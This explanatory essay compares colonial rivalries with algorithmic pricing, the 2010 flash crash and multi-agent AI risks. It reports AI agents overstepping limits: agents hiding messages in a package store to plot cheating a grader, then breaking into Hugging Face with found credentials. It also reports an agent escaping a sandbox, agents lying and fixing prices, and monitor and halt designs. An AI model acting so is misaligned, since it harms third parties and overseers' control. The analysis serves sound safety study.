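In April 2011 two Amazon sellers were offering new copies of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print biology book, for more than $1.7 million each. In *Amazon’s $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, the biologist Eisen describes checking the page daily until he worked out why. Once a day, one seller, profnath, set its price at 0.9983 times that of the other, bordeebook. Some hours later, bordeebook set its price at 1.270589 times profnath's.

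Each round therefore multiplied bordeebook's price by 0.9983 × 1.270589, or about 1.268. A book that started at $100 would cost about $1,080 after 10 rounds, $125,000 after 30 and $23.4 million after 52. The price peaked on 18 April at $23,698,655.93, so if the sellers kept to one round a day throughout, it was probably near $100 in late February. The prices spiralled like the two garrisons, but with no point at which they would level off, because any mark-up by bordeebook above about 0.17 percent would have kept them rising.

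Eisen supposes that profnath had a copy and wanted to be the cheapest seller by a tiny margin. He suspects that bordeebook had no copy and planned to buy profnath's if an order came in. It therefore had to charge more than profnath, and it relied on its better customer ratings to attract a buyer anyway. The price rose because only one seller was trying to undercut the other. If both had done so, each setting its price at 0.9983 times the other's, the same 52 rounds would have taken the price from $100 down to about $84.

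It is hard to call this overreach, because the programs only multiplied one number by another and had no freedom to choose. Their owners made the mistake by setting no maximum price. It did little harm, as Amazon also listed used copies from $35.54. On 19 April profnath's price dropped to $106.23, presumably because someone had noticed the error. Then bordeebook's price fell to $134.97, 1.27059 times as much, so its rule was evidently still running.

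### German fuel stations

Pricing software has since become more capable, and some of it learns from the results of its earlier prices. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) examines what happened when fuel stations in Germany began to use pricing software. Germany suited the study because stations there have had to report every price change to a public authority since 2013. This helps drivers find cheap fuel, but it also gives a program immediate access to the prices at the station across the road.

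No public record showed which stations had bought the software, so the team had to infer it. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Clark and Ershov, 2023), a summary by two of the study's authors, explains the method. The team looked for sudden changes in how often a station changed its price in a day, how fast it reacted to competitors, and how strongly it responded to crude oil prices and to local weather. If at least two of these four measures changed most sharply within the same four weeks, they counted the station as an adopter. About 20 percent of stations qualified, and most of the changes came in the summer of 2017, which fits the year the software became widely available.

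Simply comparing adopters with other stations could mislead, because a sharp manager might both buy the software and raise margins for other reasons. The team therefore relied on differences between brands. Head offices often help their stations pay for new technology, so a station was more likely to adopt the software if many others in its brand had, whatever its own manager was like.

By this method, adoption raised a station's margin, the gap between its price and the wholesale cost, by roughly 15 percent. Stations with no competitor nearby gained nothing. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted, and then by almost 40 percent compared with markets where none had. In an early version of the paper, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021) estimated that when both stations in a two-station market adopted, margins rose by 3.2 cents a litre and pump prices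 by 4 cents, which adds €2 to a 50-litre tank. Neither margins nor prices changed when only one station adopted.

These comparisons make it unlikely that the software simply predicted demand better, since that should have helped stations without competitors too. The timing also suggests that the programs learned something about each other, because margins in two-station markets began to rise only about a year after both stations had adopted the software. By then, each station had become more likely to respond immediately to a competitor's price cut with its own, but no more likely to follow a price rise.

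Fast responses like these remove the reason to undercut. Suppose two stations each sell 1,000 litres a day at a margin of 10 cents, earning €100 each. One cuts its price by a cent and takes all the customers. If its competitor needs a day to respond, the first station earns €180 that day, and the extra €80 makes up for eight days at the lower margin. If the competitor responds within five minutes, the extra profit is about 28 cents, and the lower margin cancels it within the hour. Preemption is worthwhile only while the rival is slow to respond. Colonial agents had weeks or months before a rival could answer a treaty, which made arriving first very valuable.

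So the programs competed less aggressively, and drivers paid higher prices. The owners probably didn't object. Software suppliers say that most of their customers let the programs run without human intervention. Clark and Ershov point out that buying such a program breaks no competition law in most countries, since the stations never communicate. They also say they know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by any of the firms.

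The study cannot establish whether neighbouring stations used the same software. If they did, a single supplier may have been setting prices for both sides, leaving little competition between them. Plaintiffs in more than 20 American lawsuits in 2022 and 2023 accused RealPage, whose software helps landlords set rents, of playing a similar role.

### The flash crash of 2010

Share traders have the opposite incentive from fuel stations, because a trader who acts a millisecond before the others can gain even if they respond immediately. On 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and recovered in about 36 minutes. The fall began in the E-mini, a contract that tracks the S&P 500 index of large American companies. The E-mini lost 5.1 percent in 13 and a half minutes, then gained 6.4 percent in the next 23.

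At 2.32 that afternoon an investment fund had started using an automated program to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion. The program's rule, according to the official report quoted in *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2014), was to sell 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. Many of the first buyers were high-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second and try not to hold much for long. They soon began selling too.

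The rule linked the fund's program to the fast traders' activity. If 10,000 contracts changed hands in a minute, the program would sell about 900 in the next. If the fast traders then doubled the volume by trading among themselves, it would sell about 1,800, even though there were no new buyers. According to FOW's trade press report *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, high-frequency traders exchanged more than 27,000 contracts between 2.45:13 and 2.45:27, or about 1,900 a second, but ended up with only about 200 more than they started with. The regulators compared this to passing around a hot potato.

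At 2.45:28 the exchange's software paused trading in the E-mini for five seconds. Prices steadied when trading resumed. The fund's program kept selling until 2.51, by which time prices were rising.

The regulators named the fund's sale as the main trigger, but they did not say it would have caused a crash on any other day. Investors were already worried about European debt, and offers to buy E-minis had fallen from $6 billion in the morning to $2.65 billion before the sale began. Chilton (2010), a commissioner at one of the regulators, concluded in his statement *Crash Cart* that "there was no one culprit".

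Kirilenko and colleagues found that high-frequency traders worsened the crash but did not cause it. These traders were much more likely than ordinary market makers, the firms that stand ready to buy and sell all day, to take the last 100 contracts at a given price just before the price moved. This is very pure preemption, since the profit comes from trading before slower investors do. It only speeds up small price changes on a calm day, but it speeds up the fall when everyone wants to sell.

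In a later version of the paper, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues add that the high-frequency traders did not change their pattern of trading as prices fell. They raced each other on 6 May in the same way as on the three days before, when nothing went wrong, so a regulator watching only the programs' behaviour would have had no warning.

Much of the damage fell on people who were not in the race. Many small investors had left standing orders to sell if a share dropped below a certain price, and some of those orders went through at prices as low as a cent. The exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60 percent above or below those at 2:40 p.m., but let many other bad trades stand.

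### AI agents with different owners

These programs could do little except set prices or place orders. An AI agent with access to a computer can also shut down a competitor's programs, as Anthropic's agents did on their shared server. Behaviour seen in real use inspired that experiment, but Anthropic does not say what the behaviour was, how often it happened or whether the agents had different owners. They could have been working for two teams in the same company, where a manager could have settled the conflict.

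Agents with different owners already meet in large numbers. According to *Agents of Chaos*, by Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, had 2.6 million registered agents within weeks of opening. In February 2026, Shapira and colleagues ran a two-week test with six agents, each on its own virtual machine. Most had an email account, and all were in chat groups with their owners and other people. Twenty researchers tried to make them misbehave. The agents obeyed strangers, leaked private information and passed unsafe habits on to each other, but the paper does not list fighting between agents among the main failures.

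In one case, a researcher asked Ash, an agent that belonged to someone else, to keep a made-up password secret and then to delete the email that contained it. Ash had no tool for deleting emails, so after she approved the idea twice, it reset its email account and lost access to its own mail. This overreach harmed Ash's owner, but a persistent stranger caused it rather than a competing agent. The test was designed to break the agents rather than to make them compete, and they rarely acted unless a person prompted them.

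There is therefore very little public evidence of conflict between rival firms' AI agents, and Anthropic's one remark is about the closest thing to a report of it. This is only weak evidence that such conflicts are rare, because a company whose agent lost might blame an ordinary fault, and one whose agent won would have little reason to announce it. Anderson's list of conquests has a similar gap.

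Developers may also be making conflict more likely by training agents to resist hostile ones. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation, Anthropic traced the lying and price-fixing by Claude models in Vending-Bench Arena partly to training meant for this purpose. The foundation says the misconduct disappeared when Anthropic left this training out of Opus 4.8, though Andon Labs reports only that Opus 4.8 colluded less than earlier models. Firms will still want their agents to be hard to exploit when bargaining with other firms' agents.

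### The break-in at Hugging Face

The best-documented case of overreach by AI agents outside a laboratory experiment involved no rivals. In July 2026 OpenAI used a set of tasks called ExploitGym to test how well its models could hack. It started tens of thousands of agents, each supposed to work alone and break into a target program through one specified weakness. This was impossible for perhaps 30 to 40 percent of the targets.

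*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs what the agents did next. Some discovered they could leave each other messages in Artifactory, a store of software packages OpenAI had given them access to. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there, mostly about how to cheat. They believed a grader would read the record of their work and fail them for getting the answer the wrong way, so they wanted to know how the grader worked. They thought they might find out from Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

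About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's technical report, they used passwords and other credentials they had found on the public internet, ran their own code on Hugging Face's production systems and downloaded four private code repositories. Their instructions allowed them to exploit only the specified weakness, and Wijk and colleagues found that the agents knew the attack was not allowed.

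All of these agents had the same principal, and one agent's success did not harm the others' chances. Some even ran experiments that would probably ruin their own tasks but teach the others something. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments, and others recruited volunteers, sometimes with a good deal of pressure. They invented signals such as HOLD and VETO to avoid interfering with each other's work. These did not always work, and the agents sometimes came into conflict, but their disputes were about how to run a joint project. The nearest colonial parallel is Archinard, who overreached by helping Marchand get around the foreign ministry's conditions.

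Cooperation made the overreach much larger, but it did not start it. More than 90 percent of the agents that were active on the message board during the attack soon joined the attack, partly out of a general inclination to help their peers, and together they did things that no single agent of similar ability probably could have done. But on 8 May, before the first message board existed, an agent with no rival or ally had already tried to break through Artifactory. It was working on a spreadsheet task and could not open the files it needed because it had no internet access. Four days later another agent, stuck on a similar task, left a note asking if anyone had its missing file.

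OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards for the July tests to see what the models could do, and most of the agents ran on a research model it never intended to release. Its ordinary products might have behaved better. OpenAI also missed an early chance to step in on 27 June, when staff traced a monitoring alarm to agents that were using Artifactory as a message board. The staff on call advised there was no need to stop the run.

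## What restrained the colonial races, and whether it would restrain AI agents

OpenAI owned every agent that attacked Hugging Face, so it had the power to stop them all. Nobody had that power over both sides at Fashoda or in Borgu. British and French officers there held back because they had orders not to start a fight and were willing to wait for instructions, and because a clash could have meant war in Europe. AI agents that work for different firms also have no common superior, so something other than one owner's order has to restrain them.

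*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) sorts possible safeguards by how much authority the agents share. One organization may govern all the agents, several organizations may agree on common rules, or the agents may meet on the open internet, where no central authority exists. The Australian government's industry department commissioned this framework and published it in August 2026, without committing to act on it. The African interior in 1885 was close to the open internet, because the Berlin rules covered only new claims on the coast.

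### Dividing the territory

Agreements on spheres of influence lasted longer than the other restraints, but they often came late or left out some territory. Britain and Germany began dividing East Africa in 1886. This did not stop Peters in 1889, but it helped Berlin disown him. Britain and France drew a line from the Niger to Lake Chad in 1890 but left out Borgu, so their officers raced for it. The convention that settled Borgu in June 1898 did not cover the Nile, where Marchand reached Fashoda 26 days later. Governments also had little interest in an agreement while they thought they were winning, as the French did in 1894.

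No African ruler signed any of these agreements, which left people inside a sphere with no rival power to turn to. Some rulers had benefited from the races. Sakwa, the ruler near Mumias, had been able to play the British and Peters off against each other, but after July 1890 Mwanga had only the British to deal with.

AI agents sometimes divide up work in a similar way. In Anthropic's game-building experiment, most of the newer models avoided clashes by keeping to their own files. This is harder when agents all draw on one limited resource. Reid and colleagues describe simulations in which AI models shared a fishery or a pasture and, in most rounds, quickly used it up although they could have sustained it. A firm that tells its agents to hold back loses out to firms whose agents take more. Reid and colleagues therefore want the platform where the agents meet to enforce quotas or charge for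 use, though Britain and France had no comparable authority above them.

A platform's rules may also fail to protect people who are not members. Reid and colleagues point out that owners who profit from their agents' price-fixing have little reason to install controls voluntarily. They want the platform to require monitoring of each agent's messages and written reasoning, and to watch for prices that rise together. But a marketplace that takes a percentage of each sale may also have little reason to prevent high prices.

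### Holding fire and asking first

Chamberlain's troops in Borgu had orders to stand their ground without starting a fight, and Salisbury had told Kitchener to avoid fighting the French. These orders worked, but they protected only Europeans. Kitchener's army had killed or wounded thousands of Mahdists at Omdurman 17 days before his peaceful meeting with Marchand.

The nearest equivalent for an AI agent is a limit on what its accounts and tools can do. Reid and colleagues recommend giving each agent only the permissions its job requires, and ensuring that no single agent can both start and approve a consequential action. Such limits are more reliable than orders, because an agent that can't disable other accounts can't lock anyone out of a server, whatever it has concluded about them. But limits can fail too, as when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face with passwords they had found on the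 public internet.

At both Bussa and Fashoda, French officers would not withdraw without orders from Paris. Reid and colleagues propose a similar rule under which AI agents would need a person's approval before any irreversible or high-value transaction. They accept that this makes the system slower. In a race, a firm whose agents ask for approval would be slowed while rivals that skip this step would not.

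Suppose two firms' agents both want a supplier's last batch of servers. One has to ask a manager, who answers in ten minutes, and the other buys the servers in two seconds. The firm that required approval gets nothing and may well drop the requirement. In Borgu, by contrast, an officer lost little by waiting, because his men already held their post.

The supplier could solve this by collecting orders for an hour and then choosing among them regardless of which came first. Both agents would then have time to ask. Reid and colleagues recommend compulsory delays for a related reason, to give people time to respond when many agents react to the same signal at once. A delay alone would not end the race for the servers, because the agents would still race to order first if the supplier waited an hour and then served the earliest order.

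### Proving whose agent it is

Colonial agents and their governments sometimes hid who the agents worked for. Delcassé denied that Marchand had a mission to Fashoda, and Stairs let Msiri take him for an enemy of the Belgians. At Waima, French soldiers attacked a British camp because they did not know it was British.

Reid and colleagues want to link every AI agent to an owner whom anyone dealing with it can verify. Each organization would also sign a record of what its agents did and keep it in a shared log that nobody could secretly alter. They note that a signature would show only that the organization had vouched for the record, not that the record was true. Reputation also depends on lasting identities, since an agent that has cheated could otherwise come back under a new name. They say that adequate standards for agent identity do not yet exist.

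With a reliable identity check, Msiri would have known that Stairs worked for Leopold's side, but not that Stairs had orders to take the country with or without Msiri's agreement. At Fashoda each officer knew whom the other served, and the crisis still lasted for weeks. Identification prevents mistakes like the one at Waima and makes denials harder, but it does little about a conflict in which both owners want the same thing.

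### Calling an agent back

Delcassé's letter of 7 September 1898, which told Marchand to settle somewhere else, could not have reached him before Kitchener did. A company can send an AI agent an order in a second, but the company still has to notice the problem and decide what to do. Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* that an OpenAI agent got onto the internet from a supposedly closed training sandbox and ran for two and a half hours.

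OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks every model running on the company's research infrastructure and halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. Output also stops if the system itself goes down, whereas in the Scramble an officer who lost touch with his capital kept following his last orders.

Software can still do a lot in 35 seconds. At the rate high-frequency traders exchanged E-mini contracts during the flash crash, they would trade about 67,000 while a halt order took effect. The 35 seconds also start only when somebody decides to intervene, and in June 2026 OpenAI's staff had found the agents' message board and let the run continue.

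OpenAI can't halt another company's agents. If a firm stops its agent during a contest, the other firm's agent may win, so both firms have a reason to hesitate. Britain and France dealt with this in Borgu by withdrawing their troops at the same time. A shared platform could pause all the agents at once, as the exchange paused trading in the flash crash. Reid and colleagues recommend automatic pauses of this kind. For shared resources, they would keep the exact triggers secret so that agents could not learn to stay just below them.

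A new order also has no effect if the agent never checks for it. In an example from Reid and colleagues, a company authorizes its agent to spend $20,000 on servers, then corrects the limit to $10,000 partway through several days of bargaining. The agent checked its authority only at the start, so it closes the deal at a price above the new limit. Marchand was in much the same position. He was still following Lebon's orders to build a post at Fashoda when Delcassé no longer wanted one there. The company's agent, however, could have received the correction instantly, but it had no instruction to check again.

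A government that could not recall its agent in time could still refuse what he had taken. Berlin did this to Peters in 1890, which settled the quarrel with Britain but did nothing for the porters he had shot or the people whose villages his men had burned. The Kaiser also gave Peters a medal, which weakened the refusal as a warning to other agents.

Disowning an AI agent's deal may be harder than disowning a colonial agent's claims. Germany could give up Peters's claims without anyone's agreement, and Britain welcomed the decision. But a supplier that has already shipped goods or hired subcontractors will object if a customer disowns its agent's order. Reid and colleagues suggest a cooling-off period before large deals take effect, and agreed procedures for disputes. Neither would help if the agent had handed over private data, because the other firm could already have copied it.

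Reid and colleagues add that dismissal does not deter an AI agent. But a developer can retrain a model and change the behaviour of every new copy, a degree of control that Berlin did not have over ambitious officers. Andon Labs' results for Opus 4.8 suggest that such changes can work, though they may reduce profit.

### Fear of war and fear of lawsuits

Fear of war did most to end the crisis at Fashoda. But it took effect after the two governments had already spent weeks escalating, and it worked only between powers that could hurt each other.

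An AI agent has no such fear, and Payne's models kept escalating under the threat of nuclear attack, so the people who own or command the agents have to supply the caution. Armed forces could again be cautious because they fear war, while companies would more often fear having to pay for the damage. Kolt doubts that the usual incentives and penalties will work on the agents themselves, and argues for new legal and technical arrangements to support liability.

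Liability has the same weakness as fear of war if only strong parties can use it. A large company can afford to sue when a rival's agent damages its servers, but a customer who has overpaid by a few dollars usually can't. American class actions deal with this by letting a few people sue on behalf of millions.

### Competitors that agree to slow down

Subscribers have used this method against an alleged agreement between AI companies to restrain their own race. On 18 September 2026, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California, seeking to represent all paying subscribers in the country. They accuse the companies of agreeing to slow AI development, which would make subscriptions less valuable (Huamani 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

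The alleged agreement was made mostly in public. On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay urging the whole industry to cooperate in slowing down and putting more effort into safety. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind each expressed agreement the same day. The plaintiffs also point to a statement signed in July, in which senior employees of several companies acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" and asked the government to support a global effort.

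The plaintiffs say they don't object to a company that slows down by itself, but they do object to companies that "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability". The July statement, however, describes why a company might be unable to slow down by itself. A company that stops while its competitors continue is like the careful buyer who loses the servers by stopping to ask a manager.

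Amodei had foreseen the legal problem and asked the US government to mediate, or at least to issue a narrow waiver for certain safety conversations. Altman welcomed the idea of federal safety requirements but said that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or a new law to begin. None of the four companies had commented on the suit by the next day. They could argue that replying to an essay is not an agreement, and the public replies alone do not show that anyone promised to delay a particular model.

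An exemption would need political support, and in September there was little. Huamani quotes Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, as saying that "there is no world" in which he would agree to one, because the companies could use it to collude. President Trump rejected the calls for regulation, and his administration wants American companies to outpace Chinese ones. The plaintiffs do not mind if the companies ask Congress for regulation or even an exemption.

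Others have made more modest proposals. Felstead (2025) argues in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that fear of antitrust law, which forbids competitors to restrain trade together, may deter companies from useful joint safety testing and information sharing. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, asked the antitrust agencies in May for safe harbors covering work on AI safety and cybersecurity. A safe harbor describes conduct that the agencies do not intend to challenge. Several of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* also wanted safe harbors restored for business collaboration in general.

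A safe harbor for joint testing would not necessarily cover an agreement on pace. Companies can tell each other about a dangerous flaw and still compete as hard as before, but if they agree to release nothing for six months, they stop competing on what customers pay for. The case for allowing such a pause depends on how dangerous the race is, and competitors are badly placed to judge that for everyone else. The colonial agreements give some support to the plaintiffs' suspicion, since rivals made peace at the expense of people who had no say. But they do not show that the plaintiffs are right about this agreement, because subscribers may also benefit from safer AI.

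A limit set by a government would answer part of the objection, but only for the people that government is accountable to. The colonial settlements were also agreements between governments. An American limit could also move the race to companies in other countries, such as China, much as the line of 1890 left Borgu open.

Companies that want a common limit also need a way to measure it. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, a scientist at OpenAI, proposed limits that developers would promise not to cross until they could monitor AI behaviour well enough. He would base them partly on perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, so a lower figure means a better model. Davidmanheim (2026) objects in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that the usual figure is an average over tokens, the pieces a model splits text into, and that Anthropic's models split text into more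 pieces than OpenAI's.

Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, with a total error of 91 on the logarithmic scale. One splits the passage into 130 tokens, for an error of 0.70 per token, and the other splits it into 140, for an error of 0.65. Only the second would be past a limit of 0.68. Dividing by the number of words instead would fix this example, and Pachocki also proposed using other measurements. Still, two companies could easily accept the same number and mean different things by it, as governments did when they agreed on boundaries that nobody had traced on the ground.

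A week later, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman offered a starting point for shared safety standards. They said competition drives progress and protects against concentrated power, and they also argued for limiting how capable AI becomes relative to people. They want to keep both aims, but an agreement that serves one can easily damage the other.

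### Where AI agents differ from colonial officers

AI agents can message a rival instantly, which mostly favours restraint. One honest message would have ended Stairs's false alarm about Thomson, and in Chupilkin's game messages made war less likely. But messages also helped Anthropic's sellers fix prices and helped Sol trick its competitors.

Reid and colleagues suggest replacing free conversation with fixed forms, which would leave agents fewer ways to collude openly. This could also make it harder for them to propose a truce. A form with a field for "I am about to act on this" might keep some of the benefit of conversation by letting agents give each other notice, as Kitchener did in his note to Marchand, without giving sellers room to discuss prices.

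AI agents also act faster than people can intervene. This favours escalation when the first move is final, as when one agent locks another out or buys the last item, because an agent that pauses may lose everything. If its rival can respond, speed favours collusion instead, as it seems to have done among German fuel stations. Speed helps restraint only if somebody has built an automatic stop in advance, because there will be no time to negotiate one.

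Unlike rival colonial officers, rival AI agents may be copies of the same model. Reid and colleagues expect that competing firms will often buy from the same few providers without knowing it. Because copies tend to think alike, this most clearly favours collusion. It can also favour restraint, as in the truces between copies of Mythos 5, or escalation, when every copy decides to strike first.

Lugard worried that peace in Borgu depended on the tempers of junior officers. If 50 pairs of posts had each had an independent 1 percent chance of a fight, the chance of at least one fight would have been about 40 percent. If identical agents held all the posts and always reacted identically, that chance would fall to 1 percent, but a fight would then break out at all 50 places at once. The expected number of fights is 0.5 in both cases. Governments could contain a single clash like the one at Waima,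 but 50 on the same morning would be much harder to explain as a mistake.

Real copies with different owners would not react quite so uniformly, but a developer should still test how a model treats its own copies. A firm that tests its agent only against other models could miss the problem.

### Whether the colonial cases add anything

There is a good case that the colonial races add little. Hammond and colleagues had already described how AI agents might fight or collude, and Kolt had applied principal-agent theory to AI agents. Reid and colleagues find that most of the strategic failures have counterparts in ordinary markets: bad-faith bargaining, price-fixing and the overuse of shared resources. Most AI agents' work is also closer to market activity than to treaty-making in Katanga. Researchers can experiment on the models themselves but can't rerun the colonial races, and in most of those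 cases it remains uncertain how much the presence of a rival changed the outcome.

This objection is right that the careers of Peters and Marchand are no basis for estimating how often AI agents will overreach. The colonial cases are more useful for studying the principals, whose letters and minutes historians can now read. Reid and colleagues explicitly leave out failures in which a human principal breaks the agreed rules. Such failures mattered a great deal in the Scramble. For example, the French colonial ministry got around the foreign ministry's conditions for Marchand's mission.

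These cases also suggest which records to examine after an incident between two firms' agents. The agent's log would show what it did and perhaps what it had permission to do. An investigator would also need the managers' messages from before the incident, to learn whether anyone had hinted that the rules did not matter. The firm's accounts from afterwards would show whether it kept the gains.
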